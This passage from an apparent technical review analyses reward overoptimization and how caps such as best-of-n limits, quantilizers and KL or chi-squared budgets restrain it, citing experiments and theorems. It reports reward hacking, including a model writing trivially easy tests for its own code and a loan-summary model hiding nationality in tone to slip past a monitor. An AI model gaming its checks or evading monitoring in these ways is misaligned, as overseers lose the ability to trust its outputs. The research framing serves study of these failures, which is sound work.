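A cautious developer could measure true quality only under light optimization and extrapolate to the peak, but this would require very precise measurements. The best-of-n formula can be written as αd(1 − x/2), where x is d divided by its value at the peak. At a tenth of the distance to the peak, the gain is therefore only 5% below what a straight line would give. To locate the peak to within about a fifth, the developer would have to know the gain to within about 1%.

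Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe a method that needs a single batch of labeled answers. They call it HedgeTune. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Sample many answers from the base policy. Score each one with the proxy and also with a more trusted judge, which could be a strong language model or a reward model too expensive to run on every candidate.
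2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's answers, so that u = 0.9 means a higher proxy score than 90% of them.
3. Work out what best-of-n would select. The highest of n random percentiles has the density n·u^(n−1), so the average true quality is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, where r(u) is the judge's average score at percentile u.
4. Find the n at which this average stops rising, which means solving ∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0. A standard numerical root-finder does this, and the result is rounded to a whole number.

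The factor 1 + n ln u in the last step is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. This dividing line is at about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. Increasing n moves probability from answers below the line to answers above it, which helps as long as the weighted average quality is higher above the line than below it.

For example, let r(u) = u − 0.5u^10. True quality then rises with the proxy score up to the 84th percentile and falls above it. The average true quality of best-of-n is n/(n+1) − 0.5n/(n+10), which is highest at n = 6.

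With this method, a developer can estimate the whole curve by reweighting one set of labeled answers, instead of running best-of-n at many values of n and judging the results. But for large n, nearly all the weight falls on a few answers. Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of selecting an answer from the top 1%, and a batch of 1,000 labeled answers contains only ten of those. The method also works only for selection among the base policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the base policy would almost never give, so a developer who uses it has to keep labeling new ones.

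Solving for the point where the curve stops rising makes sense only if there is exactly one such point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, average true quality under best-of-n either never changes direction or does so exactly once. The theorem is too general, because it fails when true quality is r(u) = u − 0.5u^10 + 0.1u^100, where u is the proxy score's quantile. Quality then partly recovers among the very highest proxy scores, so the average rises until n = 7, falls until about n = 140 and rises again. A single turn is guaranteed if true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. That condition is plausible, but a developer would have to check it in the labeled data, which is sparsest at the highest proxy scores.

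Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and made the proxy agree with true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation. Best-of-n performed worse even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, a softened version with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In the second experiment, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a larger reward model's labels and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality peaked, they could find the peak. In some runs the proxy conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best policy was the base policy.

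In both settings the experimenters knew the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that needing samples of it is a main limitation of HedgeTune. In practice a developer would use the trusted judge's scores instead, and HedgeTune would find the n at which those scores peak. If the judge shares some of the proxy's errors, that n will be too high. The judge has to be good enough to show where quality starts to fall, but it only has to score one batch, so it can be slow and expensive. A developer without such a judge would have to rely on indirect guides, such as the amount of preference data or the shape of the proxy scores' upper tail, which later sections discuss.

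### What the best n depends on

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis that compares best-of-n, on a single prompt, with a good policy that the developer would like to match. It uses two quantities to describe how hard that policy is to match. The first, ε, is the typical size of the proxy's error on the base policy's answers, measured as a root mean square. The second, C, is the density ratio of the good policy to the base policy, averaged over the good policy's answers, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence defined earlier. C is large when the base policy rarely gives the kind of answer that the good policy gives.

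For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most about

C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the C/n term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the ε√n term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the proxy greatly overrates. The two terms balance at about n = (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10, this gives roughly 22 samples for a proxy error of 0.1 and 100 samples for an error of 0.01. The missing constants make these numbers useless as actual settings, but they show how slowly the right n grows as the proxy improves.

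A developer cannot determine ε or C from the proxy scores. The error ε is measured against true quality, and C depends on how often the base policy gives answers that nobody has yet identified as good. Both vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know how many samples can be drawn before overoptimization begins, especially for each prompt separately. Their bound is a worst case, so real curves may peak later than it suggests, but it doesn't show where.

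Their lower bounds raise a different problem for premise 2. In some cases best-of-n falls short by about ε^(2/3) however well the developer chooses n, while the best possible method would fall short by about ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and a small C, that is nearly 5% of the reward scale compared with about 1%. So even a cap placed exactly at the peak of the best-of-n curve can yield noticeably less reward than the best use of the same proxy. If the good policy's largest density ratio is moderate, and not just its average, best-of-n with the right n is close to optimal.

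The method that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of optimization. It aims for a distribution in which each answer's density ratio is

(r − λ)/β if the proxy score r is above λ, and zero otherwise.

Here β sets the strength of the restraint, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example with β = 1, λ is −0.5 and the density ratios are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Exponential tilting with β = 1 gives the top answer a density ratio of 3.4, because its ratios grow exponentially with the score rather than linearly.

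To sample from this distribution, the algorithm first draws n answers from the base policy and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the base policy. Additional samples bring the result closer to the intended distribution but do not push it toward more extreme answers. For a fixed β, the quality guarantee therefore holds for every sufficiently large n.

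That guarantee limits the shortfall to about ε√C + βC + ε²/β. Raising β reduces reliance on the proxy but wastes more good answers. The best β is about ε/√C, so it depends on the same two unknown quantities as the best n. But a developer can now use more computation without accidentally optimizing harder.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimism with 8,192 samples per prompt, using Phi-3-Mini as the base policy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-n with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was 5.6% less accurate than the base policy. Pessimism with the same reward model was 0.9% more accurate than the base policy, a difference within the margin of error. With a better 3-billion-parameter reward model, both methods improved accuracy by about 12%. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not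 statistically significant. These comparisons used the best β for pessimism but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They are good evidence that a well-set restraint prevents much of the damage from a poor proxy, but they do not test whether a developer could have found the setting in advance.

### Softer selection and penalties for unusual answers

The softened version of best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues used also draws n answers, but it picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the proxy score times a scaling factor, here called the sharpness. A higher sharpness favors the top-scoring answer more strongly. At a sharpness of zero every answer is equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the base policy, and at infinity the method is ordinary best-of-n.

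Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1 the KL of this method is at most log(n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−s))), where s is the sharpness. This never exceeds s, so the sharpness caps the KL however many samples are drawn. They also bound how far the method falls short of the best possible true quality. As the sharpness increases, one part of this bound shrinks and another, which comes from the proxy's errors, grows. Under some conditions an intermediate sharpness has a better bound than ordinary best-of-n. If the proxy has no errors, ordinary best-of-n has the better bound, and softening the choice only loses quality.

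The experiment compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A 1-billion-parameter model generated up to 256 answers per prompt, and a language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. With the weak reward model, quality declined when the number of answers per prompt was large, and softer selection reduced the decline. Harmlessness scores ranged from roughly 0.50 to 0.85 with the strong reward model, but only from about 0.48 to 0.52 with the weak one. A cap was more necessary with the weak reward model, but there was also very little gain to lose by capping.

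Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that restraints like the one in inference-time pessimism, a method Block also helped develop, are too conservative. They say that keeping the whole distribution close to the base policy penalizes all unusual answers equally, including better ones. They prefer to lower an individual answer's score when the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

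They estimate this by training a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the base policy. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those in the training set and poor for unusual ones. They multiply the prediction error by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the proxy score, and best-of-n selects the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training this network requires prompts but no human labels.

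Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to n = 512 samples. They trained the second network only on GSM8K but also applied it to MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and to BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. In the table, the first number is the highest accuracy at any n and the second is the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
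|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Even with the best choice of n, the reward model alone would have scored 3.3 points below the combined method on GSM8K. This is a practical example of the gap in Huang and colleagues' theory, where a cap set exactly at the peak still forgoes quality that the same base policy and reward model could deliver. The penalty also made the choice of n much less important, since the combined method lost 1.5 points between its peak and n = 512, while the reward model alone lost 7.7.

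A developer still has to choose the weight of the penalty. On GSM8K, a wide range of weights worked. In a separate comparison, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 80.2% when the penalty made up 60% of the combined score and 81.0% at 80%, then fell to 79.8% when the penalty replaced the reward model. On the other two benchmarks, using the penalty alone was the best of the three options. Yu and colleagues explain that an unreliable reward model calls for a heavier penalty. A developer who tuned the weight on GSM8K and then applied it to BigBench-Hard would have reached 11.0% accuracy when 22.1% was possible, and would have needed correct answers to notice the difference.

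Part of the improvement may come from formatting, since unusual answers are easier to catch when they also break the instructions. In the two examples that Yu and colleagues discuss, the penalty favored a short answer in the requested format over a long, wrong one that the reward model ranked near the top.

### Settings that seem to help until they fail

All of these experiments chose or checked their settings against known correct answers or a trusted judge. Setting the quantilizer's fraction q poses the same difficulty. The proposal to set q by dividing the average error by a tolerable error came with a warning that adjusting q toward stronger optimization appears to improve performance while the risk builds up, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

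For example, suppose that one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers is terrible but has the highest proxy score of all. A quantilizer gives such an answer 1% of the time at q = 0.01, 10% of the time at q = 0.001, and every time at q = 0.0001. The ordinary answers may get better at every step until the last. A developer who tries q = 0.01 on 50 prompts has a 60% chance of seeing no failures and could reasonably decide to lower q further. Best-of-n behaves similarly, with failure rates of 1% at n = 100, 10% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

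The measured curves weaken this worry somewhat, because Gao and colleagues observed a gradual decline. But they warn that adversarial failure could bring abrupt changes, and note that other researchers had already found such transitions in some reinforcement learning environments.

A defender of quantilizers can reply that the designer only has to estimate the average error on the base distribution, which consists of ordinary behavior that people can inspect. This is an advantage over a cap that depends on the shape of the whole curve. But rare, large errors can dominate the average. In the example above, an inspector who reads 1,000 random answers has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the terrible kind, and would then set q as if it did not exist.

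Inspection also works only if people can recognize a bad answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, doubt that this will remain true. They propose training agents only on each step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, so that training does not reward long plans the overseer can't follow. They argue that the right strength for a KL penalty or early stopping is hard to judge, especially if the overseer cannot detect reward hacking, and that a quantilizer's fraction is similarly hard to assess or tune. They expect such restraints, together with fixing reward models whenever problems appear, to work in the short term but to stop working as AI systems learn strategies that people do not understand.

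Two of their experiments show this difficulty in practice. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. A developer with those thorough tests could have used them to decide when to stop training, much as HedgeTune uses its trusted judge.

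In the other experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. Decisions that used nationality earned more reward, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers detected this by changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications, a test they could design because they already knew what to look for. A developer who relied on the monitor to choose a cap would have seen the reward rise and the penalties stay near zero, with no peak.

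## Whether a KL budget limits what mild optimization is meant to limit

The overoptimization curves have KL divergence, or its square root, on the horizontal axis, so they show what a designer loses by capping KL. Premise 4 assumes that a mild optimizer also caps KL, whereas a quantilizer caps the density ratio of every answer. This limits KL too, since the KL is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, if no density ratio exceeds 10. But a policy with a KL of 2.3 nats can give some answers density ratios in the hundreds of thousands, and those answers may be the ones that worried the designer.

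### What a quantilizer guarantees

Suppose each answer a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or positive, that the proxy leaves out. The base policy gives the answer with probability p(a) and the quantilizer gives it with probability Q(a). A quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all answers gives Taylor's guarantee:

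Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times the base policy's, however highly the proxy rates the costly answers.

Taylor also proved that, of all policies whose expected cost stays within 1/q times the base policy's for every possible cost function, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. If a policy made some answer more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, a cost function that is positive only on that answer would break the limit. So every acceptable policy keeps all its density ratios at or below 1/q. A policy then gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring answers as much probability as the limit allows until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

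The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative and that its average under the base policy is tolerable. A designer who knows more, for instance that the proxy's errors are small for all short answers, may be able to do better.

The quantilizer's guarantee also covers only a single choice. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of twenty steps with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of steps 2^20, or about a million, times likelier. If the steps are independent and their harms add up, the total expected harm is still at most twice the base policy's. But harm often depends on the combination of steps, as when twenty ordinary commands together delete a database. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the guarantee, but it requires sampling and ranking whole plans.

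Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens if the part of the goal missing from the proxy can be good as well as bad. Call it the hidden reward, and suppose that its average under the base policy is at least −k. If it can never exceed a ceiling c, the quantilizer's expected true quality is at least

(expected proxy score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

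and no other policy has a better guarantee. The last term is there because hidden benefits in some of the base policy's answers may offset hidden costs in others, and the quantilizer may throw away the beneficial ones. At q = 0.1 it subtracts nine times the ceiling.

If the hidden reward has a floor but no ceiling, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. In the worst case, all the benefits belong to answers that the quantilizer excludes, and every other answer is as bad as the floor permits. The quantilizer then suffers the full loss, and a maximizer would suffer the same loss with a higher proxy score. Carey proves that the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating the base policy, depending on the numbers. If the hidden reward has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where anything the designer forgot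 to specify can only make the outcome worse.

### Best-of-n has a similar limit, but a KL budget does not

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. For an answer with base probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. No density ratio can therefore exceed n, so the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base policy's. Beirami and colleagues use the same expression in one of their bounds on KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains a more general bound on the Rényi divergences of best-of-n. This family of measures runs from KL to the logarithm of the largest density ratio, where the bound becomes log n.

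A KL budget gives no such protection, because raising the probability of an answer from p to x uses only about x·log(x/p) nats. This grows only logarithmically as p shrinks, so raising a very rare answer to a given probability does not require much more KL than raising a fairly rare one. With a budget of 2.3 nats, a policy can raise a one-in-a-million answer to a probability of 20%, or a one-in-a-billion answer to 13%. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same KL but can raise them only to one in 100,000 and one in 100 million.

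KL does limit something. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to proxies whose errors all lie within a range of width M. Optimization can then change the average error by at most

M√(KL/2).

At 0.1 nats, the bound is 22% of the range. At 2 nats it is the whole range, so it no longer constrains the average. OpenAI roughly estimated that reinforcement learning peaked at 10 nats, so the inequality gives no useful limit for a cap set near such a peak.

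### Three optimizers at the same KL

Comparing methods at the same KL shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the base policy's proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-26 has a KL of log 26 − 25/26, which is also 2.30 nats. Exponential tilting shifts the whole distribution to the right by s at a KL of s²/2, so the same KL allows a shift of 2.15.

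| Policy | Average proxy score | Largest density ratio | Chi-squared divergence | Chance of a score above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.76 | 10 | 9 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Best-of-26 | 1.98 | 26 | 12 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Exponential tilting | 2.15 | No limit | 99 | 1 in 31 |

Tilting gets the highest proxy score because it exactly maximizes that score for a given KL. The quantilizer gets 82% as much. But if the answers with scores above 4 are the ones that exploit the proxy, tilting produces them a hundred times as often as the quantilizer does. Tilting's density ratio is about 530 at a score of 4 and 39,000 at a score of 6. Normally distributed scores are a fairly favorable case for a KL budget, which can fail completely when errors have heavier tails.

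The ranking changes if the designer limits the largest density ratio instead of the KL divergence. With a limit of 26, a quantilizer averages 2.17 and best-of-26 averages 1.98.

This is a serious problem for premise 4. A designer might choose q = 0.1, calculate a KL of 2.3 nats, and estimate the lost gain from a reinforcement learning curve that peaks at 10 nats. The fitted formula for that curve gives 83% of the peak gain at 2.3 nats. But Gao and colleagues fitted it to policies trained with PPO, which reach 2.3 nats differently from a quantilizer and give different answers at that KL. Starting from the curve's peak doesn't help either, because a quantilizer with a KL of 10 nats has q = 1/22,000, and its guarantee allows a hidden cost 22,000 times the base policy's, which few designers would call mild.

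Wahi illustrates the point with a small example that has five possible answers and two alternative proxies, and calculates all the values exactly.

| Answer | Base policy | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The base policy's average true quality is 0.31. Proxy A is fairly accurate for common answers but overrates the rare answers d and e, so optimizing for it produces the familiar rise and fall in true quality. With exponential tilting, true quality peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. With best-of-n, it peaks at 0.68 when n is 8, then falls toward 0.10 as best-of-n selects answer e more often.

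Wahi does not include a quantilizer, but we can work out how one would perform. Answers c, d and e make up exactly the top 20% of the base policy, so a 0.2-quantilizer keeps them in their original proportions and mostly returns c. Its average true quality is 0.79, at a KL of 1.6 nats. At about that KL, best-of-n is well past its peak and has fallen to 0.64. A designer who had only the best-of-n curve would conclude that 1.6 nats is too much optimization, even though it is the best setting for the quantilizer.

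A designer can also compute the curve for a quantilizer from the batch of judged answers that HedgeTune uses for best-of-n, by ranking the answers by proxy score and averaging the judge's scores over the top fraction q. This would measure how much performance is lost under the right kind of cap, with the same limitations as for best-of-n.

### Carey's experiments with quantilizers

Carey also tested quantilizers directly, in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed proxies. The base distribution was a set of recorded human games.

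| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer learned | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | To lean forward and fall over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | To trap the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

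To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to imitate the players' moves in them. Carey reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the paper's description of its methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the games and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

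The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximizer in all three environments, but the maximizers were easy to beat, since each had found a way to get a high proxy reward while playing badly. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

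This is nearly the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Of the three, only Video Pinball has a ceiling on the hidden reward, because the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the score, so the guarantee applies only there. Carey names two possible problems: the quantilizer has only a sample of games to choose from, and the network copies them imperfectly. The first looks important because the top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy reward, so those networks were probably poor approximations of a quantilizer.

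The experiments provide some evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst failures of maximizing, but little evidence about what it gives up, because Carey compared it only with the two extremes and not with a reinforcement learning agent that stopped at its peak.

### A base policy that only imitates people

Both kinds of limit are only as good as the base policy. A language model's base policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so a policy can stay close to the network and still differ from what people would write.

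Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can have a small KL from an imitator of people and a large KL from the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator, being slightly uncertain, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An optimized policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the people. A designer who wants safe behavior needs the KL from the optimized policy to people to be small, but training the imitator only keeps the KL from people to the imitator small.

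Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people's behavior well. There is a variant that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts whatever earns the most reward.
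2. The data cannot rule out the variant, because both programs have made the same predictions so far.
3. The variant is only slightly longer. It has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Each extra bit halves its weight.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives some definite share of its probability to reward-seeking behavior, and an optimizer can move all of its own probability there at a cost of at most 0.69 nats per extra bit.

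If the extra description took 100 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime, however long that was. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimized policy diverged by 250 nats on single summaries. More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

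This argument applies to quantilizers too. The share of probability in step 4 also limits the density ratio, to 2^100 in the example, so a quantilizer with a small enough q could choose the same behavior. A large q does rule out a policy that gives this behavior a substantial probability while staying within a small KL budget. But the guarantee only limits bad behavior relative to the imitator, so it protects less if the imitator already gives bad behavior too much probability.

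No real network is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practice. They used the Mixtral 8x7B base model to play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, and rewarded it according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They built the policy so that its total KL over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats, instead of using the usual KL penalty.

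With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a steady reward of 0.5 per reply. The first few empty messages used most of the KL. Once the conversation was silent, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not fully carry out this strategy but used nearly all of its budget trying.

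GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and chose the base model's over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. So optimizing to 10 nats, a reasonable stopping point in OpenAI's summarization experiments, made the policy here worse than the base model. The sentiment score is a much cruder proxy than a trained reward model, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

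Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimate that if a policy always behaves like this and stays within 10 nats of the base model, the base model behaves like this in about one in 22,000 conversations, since e^10 is about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

When the same total KL budget was spread over a longer conversation, empty messages were about as frequent at 10 nats as in shorter conversations, and more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Developers who track KL per token could easily miss this, and Cohen and colleagues advise them to consider the total.

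Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a KL budget measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from people. The same reasoning works for density ratios. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for large models, and they accept that staying close to human behavior may limit how far a system can surpass it.

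### Chi-squared divergence and long tasks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the idea of a distance limit but change the distance. They assume that under the base policy the proxy has a positive correlation r with true quality. Measuring both in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. To see why, split the proxy into r times true quality plus an error that is uncorrelated with it. The error's standard deviation under the base policy is √(1 − r²), and a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can raise its average by at most √χ² standard deviations. Whatever proxy gain is left over must come from true quality.

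The three optimizers all have a KL of 2.3 nats, but the bound guarantees some improvement only if r is above 0.81 for the 0.1-quantilizer, 0.82 for best-of-26, and 0.98 for exponential tilting. These are worst-case thresholds, and tilting will often do fine with a weaker proxy. But a designer who knew only the correlation and the KL could not tell whether the proxy was good enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulations, including one in which a language model was trained on a small reward model and a larger reward model stood in for true quality. They also varied what the penalty measured. The usual method compares which actions the two policies choose in each situation, while the alternative compares how often they reach each situation and take each action there. The two methods are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. The table shows the median true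 reward for each method at its best penalty strength, where higher is better.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | |
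| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | |

For the language model, chi-squared was more consistent from run to run than KL and slightly better, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. It mattered far more whether the comparison was between actions or between the situations that the policies reach. In the glucose simulation, a controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step looks almost identical to the base policy when their actions are compared, yet its patients end up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations that the two policies reach reveals this difference.

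As language models take on longer tasks, a KL limit on individual steps may become a worse guide to how differently they behave. In the pandemic results, even the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Some of that gap comes from the proxy rather than the penalty, but a restraint that prevents disaster can still leave most of the possible benefit unused.

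### Errors close to the base policy

All these limits assume that the proxy is reliable near the base policy and inaccurate further away. Proxy B in Wahi's example violates that assumption. It is accurate or nearly accurate for four of the five answers, but it scores answer a at 0.9, even though a is worthless and the base policy already produces it half the time.

Optimization against proxy B lowers true quality from the first step. Best-of-2 cuts it from 0.31 to 0.18, at a KL of only 0.17 nats. A policy that always gives answer a has zero true quality and a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Wahi also included a restricted optimizer, meant to resemble prompt editing, that could adjust the probabilities in only one way. It ended at 0.04.

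A quantilizer does no better. Answer a makes up the top half of the base policy when ranked by proxy B, so even a 0.5-quantilizer gives it every time. The proxy overrates a by 0.9, so the average overestimate is 0.45 under the base policy and 0.9 under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, because it permits an increase by a factor of two. Chi-squared does not help either, because proxy B has a correlation of −0.43 with true quality under the base policy and so fails the condition for Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem.

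With this proxy, as in some of the runs by Khalaf and colleagues, the best cap allows no optimization. But an error this close to the base policy is easy to find, because a developer who had a competent person judge twenty ordinary answers would expect to see answer a about ten times.

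## How better proxies change the cost of a cap

Premise 5 assumes that future proxies will be about as flawed as the ones in the experiments, but developers are working to improve them. With a better proxy, true quality peaks later and higher, so a cap that stays at the old peak forgoes more quality than before. How much more depends on how far the peak moves. Larger reward models, more comparisons and programs that check answers exactly affect the peak quite differently.

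### Larger reward models

When Gao and colleagues enlarged the proxy and kept the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed, α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each coefficient changed by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. The fall in β described earlier can't continue at that rate forever, because β would reach zero and the formulas would no longer have a peak.

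Suppose a developer has put a cap exactly at the peak, at 6 nats for best-of-n or at 10 nats for reinforcement learning. The developer then switches to a better proxy, with the same α and a smaller β, and leaves the cap alone. The fitted formulas give these results:

| Change in β | New peak, best-of-n | Share of peak gain kept | New peak, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
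| None | 6 nats | 100% | 10 nats | 100% |
| 20% lower | 9 nats | 96% | 29 nats | 90% |
| 50% lower | 24 nats | 75% | 740 nats | 37% |

With β halved, reinforcement learning capped at 10 nats gains 58% more over the base policy than it did with the old proxy. But the gain at the new peak is 4.3 times the gain at the old one, so the cap now gives up most of the gain available from the proxy. The new peak, at 740 nats, is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula, so the exact figure means little. The table does show that a cap for reinforcement learning goes out of date much faster than a cap for best-of-n.

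Premise 2 still holds, because the curve is also flat around its new peak. A developer who moves the cap along with the peak gives up no more than before, but has to find the peak again for every new proxy. Gao and colleagues suspected, on evidence they describe as weak, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss. If so, a developer could use the loss to judge whether an old cap still fits.

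### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β followed less regular trends than they did with model size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the models needed new data and not just more training. Larger models did not need much less data to do noticeably better than chance, although Gao and colleagues note that other findings at OpenAI contradict this. Below about 2,000 comparisons, a cap sacrifices almost no improvement, since optimizing against a proxy that is no better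 than chance gains nothing.

Aouad and colleagues set out to find how the useful KL budget should grow with the data. Their theory imagines a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each prompt makes a random share of these answers relevant. A policy sees the results of some comparisons and then picks a relevant answer. Its average gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

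σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where

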